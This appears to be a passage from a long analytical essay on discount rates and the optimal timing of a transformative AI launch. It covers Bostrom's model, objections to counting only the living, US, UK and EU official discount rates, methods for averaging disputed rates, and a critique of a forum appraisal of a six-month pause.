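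Endless delay is possible even if every individual is consistent. Bostrom suggests that the people who control the launch may always be neither very old nor very sick, and so prefer to wait for decades. After those decades, younger people have replaced them and prefer to wait too. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that could set the date freely. A rule agreed in advance that ties the launch to a level of risk would be harder to postpone than a date.

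### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom first criticizes Bostrom's decision to leave out later generations. Bostrom's earlier work, including "Astronomical Waste", gave those generations most of the weight. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will treat the new results as advice, and calls Bostrom's statement that the paper considers only existing people "a kind of deniability clause".

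He is especially troubled that an immediate launch can be the best choice in the model even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. That result requires no discounting and no prospect of safety progress. At a 3% discount rate, never launching is best in this case, whether AI leaves the quality of life unchanged or doubles it. A modest discount rate therefore removes the most shocking result but doesn't answer the broader objection.

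Haggstrom also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He thinks the average person would be incredulous if offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also argues that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject the paper never mentions.

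Jan Kulveit made a related objection on LessWrong. He argued that people want to live in a world they understand, and that they want their children to be happy and the world to continue. He also said the comparison with risky surgery leaves out that a patient can refuse. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who has the right to make it, and that people's concern for their children conflicts with their concern for ageing parents. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis. He also said he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

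Another commenter compared the approach to being willing to kill other people to avoid one's own death. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that governments in practice give little weight even to foreigners, let alone to people who might live thousands of years from now. The commenter replied that governments plan decades or centuries ahead on climate and nuclear waste, and that any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom conceded that governments follow no consistent moral view, but said they spend far more on their present citizens than on such long-term problems.

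The argument about infertility seems stronger to me. It shows that people who care mostly about the living can still care a great deal about whether anyone comes after them. Other participants doubted this, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked without further explanation, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. The important question for the launch date is how much weight on future generations is enough to change it, so neither side needs to show that people care equally about all generations.

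### The formula when future people count

If future people count and the population stays constant, the yearly extinction hazard replaces individual mortality in the threshold:

$$p^*=\frac{(h_0+\rho)-\frac{q_0}{q_1}(h_1+\rho)}{h_0+\rho+s}.$$

Suppose this hazard is 0.1% before launch and 0.01% afterwards, with doubled quality, a launch risk of 20% and 10% yearly safety progress. The best wait then depends on who counts:

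| Pure time preference | Only people now alive | Everyone, including future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 years | 30 years |
| 1% | none | 13 years |
| 3% | none | 5 years |
| 5% | none | 2 years |

Counting everyone also lowers the switching ratio to $1+(h_0-h_1)/s$, which is about 1.01 here, so discounting favours an earlier launch if AI makes life more than about 1% better. Bostrom's finding that discounting can favour waiting holds almost only when we count just the people already alive and the main benefit is a longer life.

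The constant population is a simplification. If people lived for 1,400 years and births continued as now, the population would grow much larger. At a 1% rate, including that growth raises the threshold from 5.1% to 8.1% and shortens the best wait from 13 years to about nine.

An appraiser can also give future people partial weight. With a constant population and a 1% discount rate, a short wait is better than an immediate launch if the welfare of people not yet born counts at least 11% as much as the welfare of the living. At a 3% discount rate, the required weight is 42%. So at a low discount rate, even people who care far more about themselves and their families than about future generations have a reason to wait.

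## Applying government discount rates to a delay

The government usually sets the discount rate that an official must use to appraise a delay. Most prescribed rates are for money, so the official has to work out what they imply for human welfare. In late 2026, American agencies had to use 3% and 7%, while Britain was lowering its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. Applied directly to welfare, any of these rates rules out the ten-year delay, even if the delay were certain to make the launch safe. But most of each rate doesn't belong in a welfare calculation. The British rate includes only 0.5% for pure time preference, and at 0.5% a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers launch risk by about two percentage points.

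### The American rates

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues two circulars on discounting. Circular A-4 covers regulation, so it would apply if an agency made developers postpone a launch. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes and investments.

The current version of A-4 dates from 2003. Agencies that follow it must use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the 3% rate is for consumption and the 7% rate is for investment. When a rule has important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

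In November 2023, OMB replaced the two rates with a single rate of 2%. The change came mostly from new data. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that OMB used almost the same method as in 2003, and that its two small changes to the method both raised the estimate. The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. President Trump then ordered OMB to revoke it, and the 2003 version returned in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

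On 8 April 2025, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94 and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The 1992 version uses a real discount rate of 7%, which approximates the pre-tax return on an average private investment.

An appendix to A-94 gives another set of rates, which OMB updates every year. An appraiser can't use these for a delay, because OMB (2026) limits them to cost-effectiveness studies and lease-or-buy decisions, and does not allow them for regulatory analysis or the benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

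### The British and European rates

The British Treasury sets its discount rates in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects. It announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget. The cut followed an independent review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

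The table compares the schedule before the cut, as HM Treasury describes it, with the one that *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended. Only the new headline rate of 3% should be read as settled policy.

| Years from now | Before the cut | Recommended for ordinary projects | Recommended for "social insurance" projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
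| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | Not counted | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row, so a benefit in year 40 is discounted at the first rate for 30 years and at the second for ten. The rates fall in later years because long-run growth is uncertain. Before the cut, the Treasury had a separate rate of 1.5% for health.

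The European Commission publishes a toolbox for officials who assess proposed laws. It lowered its recommended real discount rate from 4% in the 2017 edition to 3% in the 2021 edition, so an appraiser should check the figure in the edition in force. In *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the Commission asks for a method that covers the full period in which a measure has significant effects. That period has no obvious end when a decision could cause human extinction.

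### What the British rate contains

Before the cut, the Treasury built its 3.5% from three parts:

| Part of the 3.5% | Size | Treatment in a welfare calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | Keep it |
| Allowance for catastrophe | 1% | Replace it with an explicit extinction hazard |
| Growth term (curvature of 1 times growth of 2%) | 2% | Leave it out |

A welfare calculation already allows for growth, so including the growth term in the discount rate would count growth twice. Without that term, the rate is 1.5%. The Treasury's 1.5% rate for health also omits the growth term, as Freeman and Groom explain.

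At 1.5%, a ten-year delay has to lower launch risk by 6.5 percentage points. This is still too strict, because the catastrophe allowance includes risks that don't apply here. According to Freeman and Groom, it covers existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". Human welfare can't become obsolete the way a hospital can, and individual deaths don't belong in the rate if the appraisal counts everyone, including people born later. That leaves only existential risk, excluding any AI risk that the calculation already counts as launch risk.

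If the whole 1% were an extinction hazard, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next century. The hazard would also add a 9.5% chance of extinction over ten years, almost equal to the launch risk in the ten-year example.

The forecasts used earlier put the extinction hazard, including the risk from AI, at between 0.013% and 0.08% a year. With a pure time preference of 0.5%, a ten-year delay must cut launch risk by 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile if the hazard is a constant 0.08% a year, and by 2.1 points if there is no hazard. Most of the 6.5 points required at the health rate therefore comes from the catastrophe allowance. An official who used the health rate would reject a ten-year delay that cut launch risk from 10% to 5%, even though the delay would be worthwhile at the Treasury's rate of pure time preference.

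### Why the new 3% is harder to split

Freeman and Groom recommend the same headline number that ministers adopted, but they build it differently. They keep pure time preference at 0.5%, raise curvature from 1 to 1.25 and lower growth from 2% to 1.5%. They then subtract 0.5% because the possibility of a severe economic disaster makes saving more valuable. The sum is

$$0.5\% + 1.25\times 1.5\% - 0.5\% = 1.875\%.$$

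After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines, they round it up to 2%. They add 1% because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy, and so tend to be largest when people need them least. This replaces the old catastrophe allowance, which was also 1%.

An appraiser who subtracts the new growth term from 3% gets 1.125%, and a required reduction of 4.8 points. The 1.125% is not a welfare rate, because it includes the 1% for economic risk, the deduction for disasters and the rounding. In a welfare calculation that covers each possible future, the curvature of utility already accounts for both kinds of risk, so only the 0.5% remains and the required reduction is again 2.1 points.

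The change also affects health. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate 1.5% rate, convert each year's health into money and discount the money at the standard rate. If the money value of health rises by 2% a year, health is effectively discounted at about 1.5% under the old 3.5% standard rate, as before, and at about 1% under the new 3% rate. In the ten-year example, this lower rate for health cuts the required reduction from 6.5 to 4.2 points.

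### Why 7% cannot be split this way

Economists built the British rates from separate parts, but the American 7% is an estimate of what investments earn before tax. Part of that return goes to tax, and the rest compensates investors for risk as well as for waiting. Subtracting 2% for growth leaves 5%, but most of that could be due to risk and tax rather than impatience.

Compensation for risk can make up much of a market return, as Freeman and Groom's figures for Britain show. Inflation-protected government bonds yield about 2% a year, and shares are expected to earn about five percentage points more than safe assets, or roughly 7% in total. But people who buy shares needn't be less patient than people who buy bonds. To estimate pure time preference, an appraiser could start from the safe 2%, subtract Freeman and Groom's growth term of 1.875% and add back their 0.5% for disasters. The result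 is about 0.6%, which gives a required reduction of 2.6 points for the ten-year delay. Using the full 7% as a welfare rate would raise the required reduction to 40.6 points.

In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes contrasts the Treasury's 3% discount rate with a five-year government bond yield of about 5%. The two aren't directly comparable, because the Treasury's rate is real and the bond yield presumably includes expected inflation.

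A return on capital measures what society gives up when a public project takes money from private investment. The British Treasury used such a rate until 2003. Freeman and Groom trace the practice to the early 1970s, when the Treasury worried that nationalised industries earned much less than private companies. If delaying AI would stop profitable investment, an appraiser should include the lost income on the delayed path. Raising the discount rate on welfare would instead reduce the weight given to every later year of human life, including years the investment would not affect.

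### The example at official rates

The next table shows the result if an appraiser applies each official rate to welfare anyway. Launch risk today is 10%, so a required reduction of more than 10 percentage points is impossible to achieve.

| Rate | Where it comes from | Ten-year delay, AI doubles welfare | Two-year delay, AI doubles welfare | Ten-year delay, AI raises welfare by a sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
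| 0.5% | Pure time preference in the British rate | 2.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 1.5% | British health rate before the cut | 6.5 points | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 2% | American rate in the 2023 circular | 8.9 points | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 3% | New British rate and lower American rate | 14.0 points (impossible) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 3.5% | Old British rate | 16.8 points (impossible) | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
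| 7% | Higher American rate | 40.6 points (impossible) | 6.0 points | 4.3 points |

At a 7% discount rate, one unit of welfare a year forever is worth 14.3 units today. In the version where AI doubles welfare, a ten-year wait in which nobody learns anything loses 5.8 units, and removing the entire launch risk recovers only 1.4 of them. At 3.5%, the loss is 6.7 units and removing the risk recovers at most 4.0.

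Recent policy changes would affect the results for an official who misused the rates in this way. Under the 2023 American circular, a ten-year delay could have counted as worthwhile if it removed nearly all the launch risk. Now that the 2003 version is back, it couldn't, however much launch risk it removed. The British cut from 3.5% to 3% raises the longest delay that could ever be worthwhile from 6.4 to 7.4 years, which still rules out a ten-year delay.

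Britain's schedule of falling discount rates helps the case for delay only a little. Applying the old schedule to welfare instead of a constant 3.5%, and continuing its last rate forever, lowers the reduction in launch risk needed to justify a ten-year delay from 16.8 to 15.1 percentage points. The schedule recommended for ordinary projects lowers it to 12.3 points. Both figures still exceed the entire launch risk.

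### Extinction and very large changes

A time limit can distort the result even when the rate is low. If the appraisal ignores everything after 125 years, as the old British rules did, the required reduction at 0.5% rises from 2.1 to 4.7 points. With the same limit and no discounting, the required reduction is 3.5 points, whereas any reduction would be enough if the appraisal counted the whole future. The limit matters little when appraising a road, but it excludes most of what extinction would destroy.

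For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom would replace the limit with an explicit welfare analysis. They recommend the same approach for transformational projects, which they say may even change the economy's growth rate. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), by a group from the actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, includes technological innovation among the challenges that involve transformational change. A delay to transformative AI is a clear case for such analysis.

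The growth forecasts behind the British rates show why. Many respondents to the reviewers' survey expected consumption growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. If AI raised growth to 10% instead, Freeman and Groom's formula would give a safe rate of 12.5% rather than their 1.875%.

Adding up money at a fixed official discount rate can produce absurd results. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year before a safe launch and 10% after it, as in the earlier growth example. An appraiser compares an immediate launch with a ten-year delay and adds up the lost consumption over 125 years. Each person appears to lose about 50,000 years of today's consumption at a 3% discount rate, and about 760 years at 7%. If the appraiser instead values the loss as welfare, with a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 0.5%, it is worth 6.7 years of today's consumption. Both official rates greatly overstate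 the loss, and 3% overstates it more because it gives more weight to the distant years, when people would be extraordinarily rich even with the delay.

There is less about human extinction in British guidance. HM Treasury's older *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) dealt with irreversible transfers of wealth between generations over more than 50 years, which assumes that later generations will exist to receive it. Freeman and Groom mention extinction in a passage about the environment, but presumably mean the extinction of species. They recommend a real options approach, which values the chance to wait and learn before doing something irreversible. A dangerous AI launch is similar, since people can launch later if they wait but can't reverse a launch that kills everyone.

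Their lower rate for social insurance doesn't fit AI safety work that aims to prevent extinction. They recommend 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off when society is in serious trouble and an extra pound does more good than usual. But if the launch ends in extinction, nobody is left to receive the pound, and if safety work makes it succeed, people will be richer than they are today. The 1.5% rate matches the old health rate only by coincidence, and it too is a rate for money.

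### When official rates make waiting look too costly or too cheap

Ordinary government discount rates usually make waiting look worse than it is if the appraisal counts everyone, including people born later, and AI improves each year of life. Under those conditions, any growth term or excessive catastrophe allowance in the rate biases the appraisal against waiting. This can reverse the verdict. For example, lowering launch risk from 10% to 7% justifies a ten-year delay at a rate of 0.5% but not at 1.5%. At 3%, even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify that delay.

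A high discount rate can cause the opposite error if the appraisal counts only people now alive and AI mainly makes their lives longer, because it shrinks the value of the centuries of life they would gain. The next table uses Bostrom's model and assumes no change in the quality of life. The best wait is calculated from an initial launch risk of 20%, with safety progress of 10% a year. The last column uses an initial risk of 10%, as in the ten-year example.

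| Rate | Present value of life after a launch | Best wait | Required reduction for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 175 years | 1.0 years | 4.4 points |
| 1.5% | 64 years | 1.7 years | 4.2 points |
| 3% | 33 years | 2.6 years | 4.0 points |
| 7% | 14 years | 4.8 years | 3.3 points |

An official who uses a 7% discount rate would therefore accept a two-year delay that lowered launch risk by 3.5 percentage points, although the same delay would be a mistake at 0.5%. The required reduction differs here by only about one point between the lowest rate and the highest. This difference is much smaller than the error in the opposite direction when the calculation counts everyone.

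Using official rates can also understate the harm from deaths that AI would have prevented during the wait. Suppose someone dies in ten years of a disease that AI would have cured, and would otherwise have lived for another 40 years. At a 0.5% discount rate, the loss is worth 34.5 years of life today. At 3%, it is worth 17.3, about half as much. An agency understates this harm if it assigns a fixed monetary value to each life and discounts deaths at the same rate as money. Whether that makes the whole appraisal too favourable to delay depends on how the agency values extinction, because the same practice also reduces the value of the later years that extinction would destroy.

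A single discount rate can also understate the risk reduction needed to justify waiting if humanity faces other dangers that AI would remove. Read literally, the British catastrophe allowance implies an extinction hazard of 1% a year. If a successful launch would lower that to 0.01%, and pure time preference is 0.5%, the required reduction for a ten-year delay is 11.8 points, which is impossible. A single rate of 1.5% gives only 6.5 points, because it assumes the same hazard before and after the launch. But if AI would lower the hazard from 0.2% to 0.01%, the correct figure is 3.9 points, and the 1.5% rate again overstates the required reduction.

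### The length of the delay and the gain in welfare

An error in the rate matters less for short delays. A two-year delay at 7% is equivalent to a ten-year delay at 1.4%. Using 3% instead of 0.5% raises the required reduction by about 12 points for a ten-year delay, but only two points for a two-year delay. For the shift of about two months that Lifland's group projected from a 60-to-90-day waiting period, the required reduction is only about half a point even at 7%.

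An official who finds that 3% makes a delay "impossible" should therefore check whether the appraisal describes the delay that anyone has proposed.

A shorter delay usually makes less difference to safety too. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. Two years would then lower the risk from 10% to 8.1%, and ten years would lower it to 3.5%. If AI doubles welfare, the two-year delay is worthwhile at discount rates up to about 2.3%, and the ten-year delay at rates up to about 1.5%. Both delays are therefore worthwhile at the Treasury's rate of pure time preference, but not at its new headline rate. The British health rate is just low enough for the ten-year delay to be worthwhile.

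If AI raises welfare by only a sixth, both delays pass at every rate in the table. At 7%, the two-year delay needs a reduction of 0.6 points and produces one of 1.9, while the ten-year delay needs 4.3 and produces 6.5. An official who must use 7% and expects AI mainly to make people richer could therefore support a ten-year delay, while a colleague who uses 3% and expects AI to double welfare would have to reject it.

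## Reporting a verdict when the rate is disputed

An office may have to issue a single verdict on a delay even though its staff disagree about pure time preference. Suppose half of them favour 0.1% and half favour 3%. Averaging the rates gives 1.55%, at which a ten-year delay must lower launch risk by 6.7 percentage points to be justified. If the office instead averages the welfare totals calculated at each rate, the delay must lower risk by only about 0.7 points. The argument for averaging totals is strong when people are unsure about future interest rates or growth, but it applies to ethical disagreement only if welfare totals under different rates can be compared.

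### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers an investment that pays off centuries from now. Nobody knows what capital will earn over that time. A technology we can't yet imagine could speed up growth, or people could end up disappointed in a crowded, polluted world. He argues that an appraiser should average the discount factors of the possible futures instead of their discount rates.

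Suppose the interest rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. A dollar in 100 years is worth 36.8 cents today at 1% and 0.7 cents at 5%. The average is 18.7 cents, which is what a constant rate of about 1.7% would give. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only 5 cents.

If scenario $j$ has probability $p_j$ and a constant rate $r_j$, the effective rate from one moment to the next in year $t$ is

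$$R(t)=\frac{\sum_j p_j e^{-r_jt}\,r_j}{\sum_j p_j e^{-r_jt}}.$$

The effective rate is an average of the possible rates, but each rate's weight shrinks as its own discounting compounds. By year 100, the 5% scenario has 1.8% of the weight, and the effective rate is about 1.1%. As $t$ grows, the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate, here 1%.

Weitzman's result requires rates to stay different across scenarios for a very long time. If they all soon returned to the same average, little long-run uncertainty would remain. Weitzman also assumes that the investment is small compared with the economy and that its payoff is unrelated to which scenario occurs. Neither assumption holds for transformative AI. The British schedule of falling rates is similarly based on uncertain growth, so it is no more suitable for a launch decision. The remedy is again to average welfare across the possible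 growth paths.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier converted the cost of an investment into future money, whereas Weitzman converted the benefit into present money. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.72 at 1% and $148.41 at 5%, an average of $75.57. A project that costs a dollar today must therefore return at least $75.57 in a century by Gollier's method, but only $5.34 by Weitzman's.

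| Years from now | Effective rate, averaging present values | Effective rate, averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolve the puzzle by pointing out that a future dollar does different amounts of good in the two scenarios. With logarithmic utility, people consume the same amount today in both, but after a century those who earned 5% consume 55 times as much as those who earned 1%. An extra dollar is therefore worth a fifty-fifth as much to them. Weighting the future values accordingly lowers the required return from $75.57 to $5.34, the same figure as averaging present values gives.

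The agreement holds for other utility functions too. If the appraiser weights every dollar by its marginal utility, moving the costs and benefits to another date can't change the verdict, because people who save optimally are indifferent between a dollar now and that dollar plus interest later. With these functions, present consumption may differ between scenarios, which changes the weights, but the effective rate still falls towards its lowest possible value.

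Freeman (2010) also sides with Weitzman. He proves that averaging future values can lead even a risk-neutral planner to reject projects that would raise expected utility.

### Averaging over ethical views

The same mathematics can combine the views of people who disagree. Brody and Hughston average the discount factors of people who each have a constant rate. With any finite number of people, the person with the lowest rate determines how the group discounts the far future. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean $L$, the group's weight on year $t$ is $1/(1+Lt)$.

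That weight falls very slowly. With a mean rate of 1.1%, as in the expert survey, the group gives welfare in 1,000 years about 8% of the weight it gives welfare today, compared with 0.002% at a constant 1.1%. If the future never ends, its total value is infinite, and any reduction in launch risk justifies a ten-year wait. If humanity lasts 10,000 years, the wait must reduce launch risk by 0.9 percentage points to be justified, compared with 4.7 at the constant rate.

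The office's even split between 0.1% and 3% works in the same way:

| In units of humanity's present yearly welfare | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 3% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a ten-year wait that teaches nothing | 8.0 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Value of each point of risk removed | 19.8 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| Required risk reduction | 0.4 points | 14.0 points (impossible) | 0.7 points |

Delay loses about as much value at a discount rate of 0.1% as at 3%, but each percentage point of risk reduction is worth 40 times as much at 0.1%. The lower rate therefore contributes almost 98% of the average benefit. Even if one staff member in 20 favoured 0.1% and the rest favoured 3%, a delay that cut launch risk from 10% to 5% would be worthwhile on average.

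A small minority can have even more influence if its rate is zero. Suppose humanity lasts a million years if it survives the launch. With a 1% weight on a zero rate and 99% on a 3% rate, the required reduction is only 0.03 points. In another paper, on global warming, Weitzman warns that a tiny probability of a near-zero rate of pure time preference can make the expected harm very large.

Averaging different discount rates, like hyperbolic discounting, can lead the office to reverse its own plan. Suppose it must decide today whether to add a ten-year delay to a launch due in 100 years. It would require the delay to lower launch risk by at least 0.42 points. If nobody changed their mind and the office repeated the calculation with the same even split when the launch date arrived, it would require 0.73 points. It would therefore approve a delay that lowers the risk by half a point, then cancel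 it 100 years later.

### Whether the totals can be compared

The 0.7-point result assumes that one unit of present welfare has the same value under both views. The office could equally well assume this about a unit of welfare in year 100. For supporters of 3%, present welfare would then have a weight of 20 and welfare in year 100 a weight of 1, instead of 1 and one twentieth. Their view is the same, but the average now requires 4.6 points instead of 0.7.

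This closely resembles the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, but marginal utility can't resolve this one. The staff may agree completely about how rich people will be in 2126 and still disagree about how much those people's welfare matters. Averaging also treats the even split as the probability that each rate is correct. Someone who thinks a rate of time preference is a policy choice, with no correct value to discover, has no reason to accept this.

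The office could instead scale the totals so that the whole future after a safe launch is worth the same under each view. The required reduction would then be 6.2 points. It could also let each view vote on its own verdict. For a delay that lowers launch risk from 10% to 5%, these methods disagree:

| Method | Required reduction | Verdict on a cut from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the totals in units of present welfare | 0.7 points | Wait |
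| Average the totals in units of welfare in year 100 | 4.6 points | Wait |
| Give each view's whole future the same value | 6.2 points | Launch |
| Average the two rates | 6.7 points | Launch |
| Let each view vote | None | Tie |

Voting doesn't measure how much each side thinks is at stake. If 51% of the staff favoured a 3% discount rate, they would win every vote on a ten-year delay, even if the delay made AI completely safe. Averaging totals, by contrast, can let a few people with very low rates outweigh everyone else. An office should not use any of these methods by default without disclosing it. If it averages across ethical views, it should publish each view's verdict and state how it made the totals comparable.

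Sometimes the staff can avoid the dispute by changing the proposal. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, a five-year delay lowers launch risk from 10% to 3.3%. That reduction of 6.7 points just exceeds the 6.5 points required at a 3% discount rate and easily exceeds the requirement at 0.1%. Both sides can then support the delay without agreeing on the rate.

### What to put in the report

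A report should show the required risk reduction for a range of inputs, so that readers can find the result for their own assumptions. The next table does this for the example in which a safe launch raises growth from 2% to 10%. Launch risk again starts at 10%. "No other danger" means an extinction hazard of zero. In the other rows, the hazard is 0.2% a year until a successful launch lowers it to 0.01%.

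| Pure time preference | Other dangers | η = 1, two-year delay | η = 1, ten-year delay | η = 2, two-year delay | η = 2, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No other danger | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | AI lowers the hazard | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | No other danger | 0.8 | 4.3 | 0.01 | none |
| 1% | AI lowers the hazard | 1.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 3% | No other danger | 1.2 | 6.6 | none | none |
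| 3% | AI lowers the hazard | 1.5 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Time preference changes the requirement for a ten-year delay more than the other dangers do at a curvature of 1, but the other dangers matter far more at a curvature of 2. If AI would lower the hazard, the requirement then stays between 1.5 and 1.8 points whether time preference is 0.1% or 3%. Staff who agree on the higher curvature therefore have little reason to keep arguing about time preference and should try to estimate the hazard instead. If AI did more than raise consumption, the improvement in yearly welfare would need its own grid.

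The report should also give the rate of time preference at which the verdict changes. Suppose safety researchers expect a ten-year delay to lower launch risk from 10% to 5%, and curvature is 1. Waiting is better if time preference is below about 1.3%, or below about 0.6% if AI would also lower the hazard. Readers can then judge whether the true rate is likely above or below the threshold, which is easier than choosing an exact rate.

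*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports how low the discount rate would have to be for a pause in science as a whole to be better. With the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, the rate would have to be well below 0.2%. In another case, the verdict changes at 1.4%.

It also helps to say which inputs don't matter. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether an AI lab that needs more computing power for safety research should take it from customers or from research that makes AI more capable. Taking it from customers loses less if finishing the period of rapid AI progress would improve their services by more than a certain threshold. Gan shows that this threshold depends on the losses from delay and the amount of extra safety learning, but is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or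 25%. A regulator could therefore choose where the computing power comes from without first settling which of those two estimates is right.

People who find a rate of time preference too abstract can instead state how much extinction risk they would accept to avoid a one-year delay. In one online discussion, participants' answers to a similar question about existential risk ranged from 0.002 percentage points to nearly 1. In the version of the example where AI doubles welfare, those answers correspond to rates of about 0.005% and 2.5%. One participant answered 0.1 points after allowing for wars and other shocks during the delay, which corresponds to a rate of 0.25%. The conversion is rough because some participants were thinking mainly of deaths among people now alive.

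### Checking someone else's appraisal

A reader can often find a discounting mistake from an appraisal's own numbers. The following tests require only the spreadsheet, or enough detail to rebuild it.

| Possible mistake | Test | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A money rate applied to welfare | Divide the value of a future with constant welfare by one year's welfare | The answer is about 29 (a rate of 3.5%) rather than 200 (a rate of 0.5%) |
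| Extinction risk counted twice | Raise launch risk from zero to 10% | The expected weight on year 100 falls by much more than 10% |
| One growth rate for every outcome | Extend the period covered from 50 to 100 years | The total value of fast growth rises many times over |
| An unstated population | Set the individual death rate to zero | The loss from extinction changes, so the appraisal counts only people now alive |
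| A delay treated as a ban | Shorten the delay to one day | The cost of waiting hardly falls |

An answer of 29 in the test for a money rate suggests that the appraisal used one, but doesn't prove it. An appraisal that counts only people now alive, with a death rate of 2.5% and time preference of 1%, also gives 29, so the population test is needed as well.

A comparison can also mix money rates with welfare rates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* takes 1.1%, the lowest long-run rate in the 2023 American circular, and compares it with the rates at which the paper's verdict changes. The circular's rate is for consumption, while the paper's rates are for welfare. The equivalent welfare rate would probably be lower than 1.1%, so the comparison makes a pause look somewhat less attractive than it should.

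If an appraiser converts a 10% launch risk into a yearly hazard but also keeps the launch risk, the expected weight on year 100 falls by 69% instead of 10%. This double counting can be harder to see when the hazard is part of a general discount rate. Growiec and Prettner note that their rate may reflect many motives, including fear of individual death or human extinction, but their model also has a separate probability of extinction from AI. Anyone who uses their framework should choose a discount rate that excludes the risk of extinction from AI.

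The growth test works because totals measured in money can grow very quickly as the period lengthens. At 10% growth and a fixed 5% discount rate, extending the period from 50 to 100 years multiplies the present value of consumption by 13. If the appraiser instead adds up welfare, with a utility curvature of 2 and a time preference rate of 1%, the total rises by only about 60%.

Treating a delay as a ban usually makes waiting look worse than it is. In the ten-year example at $\rho = 1\%$, the loss from a ban is more than ten times the loss from a wait that teaches nothing. Wolfers (2026) makes a similar assumption in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, even though it works against his position. Asked whether slowing down would mean losing the huge American bet on AI, he answers that people should be more comfortable with losing it, because the investment amounts to only a year or two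 of GDP growth. A slowdown needn't lose the whole investment. But the money invested doesn't measure what people would gain from AI, so the comparison can't show how long a delay is worthwhile.

### A forum appraisal of a six-month pause

*The AI Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's paper of almost the same name to the six-month pause considered earlier. It assumes growth of 30% a year while AI runs and 2% otherwise. The yearly extinction risk while AI runs is 1% without a pause, and the post assumes a pause lowers it to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The post finds that a pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

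The appraisal fails the test for a money rate. It discounts welfare at 2% to 4% because this is roughly what governments use, citing the White House's 2% and Britain's 3.5% in a footnote. Those rates already allow for growth, which the post's utility function counts again.

This matters greatly at a curvature of 2. In the model's solution for that case, the planner runs AI for 3.4 years at a discount rate of 4% and 2.4 years at 2%. Below about 0.64%, the planner never runs it, because extinction destroys too much for faster growth to be worth the risk. The British rate includes 0.5% for pure time preference. At a discount rate of 0.5%, AI is worth running only if its yearly risk falls below about 0.82%. Neither of the post's assumed cuts would bring the risk that low, so the choice is whether to use AI at all, rather than whether to pause for six months.

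*The AI Dilemma* is mostly sound on extinction risk. It lets the discount rate include extinction risk from other sources and keeps the risk from AI separate. But the British 3.5% rate already includes an allowance for catastrophe, so adding more for those other sources would count some of that risk twice. Using one rate throughout also assumes that AI does nothing to reduce other dangers.

The post passes the growth test, since it calculates welfare separately for the years with and without AI. It also states that the population is constant and that the planner discounts at the same rate as individuals. But its pause calculation assumes that AI doesn't lengthen anyone's life, and it doesn't count deaths during the wait as a loss. A reader who cares mainly about people now alive would need a different model. The post doesn't confuse a pause with a ban, but it assumes that pausing research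 for six months delays deployment by six months.

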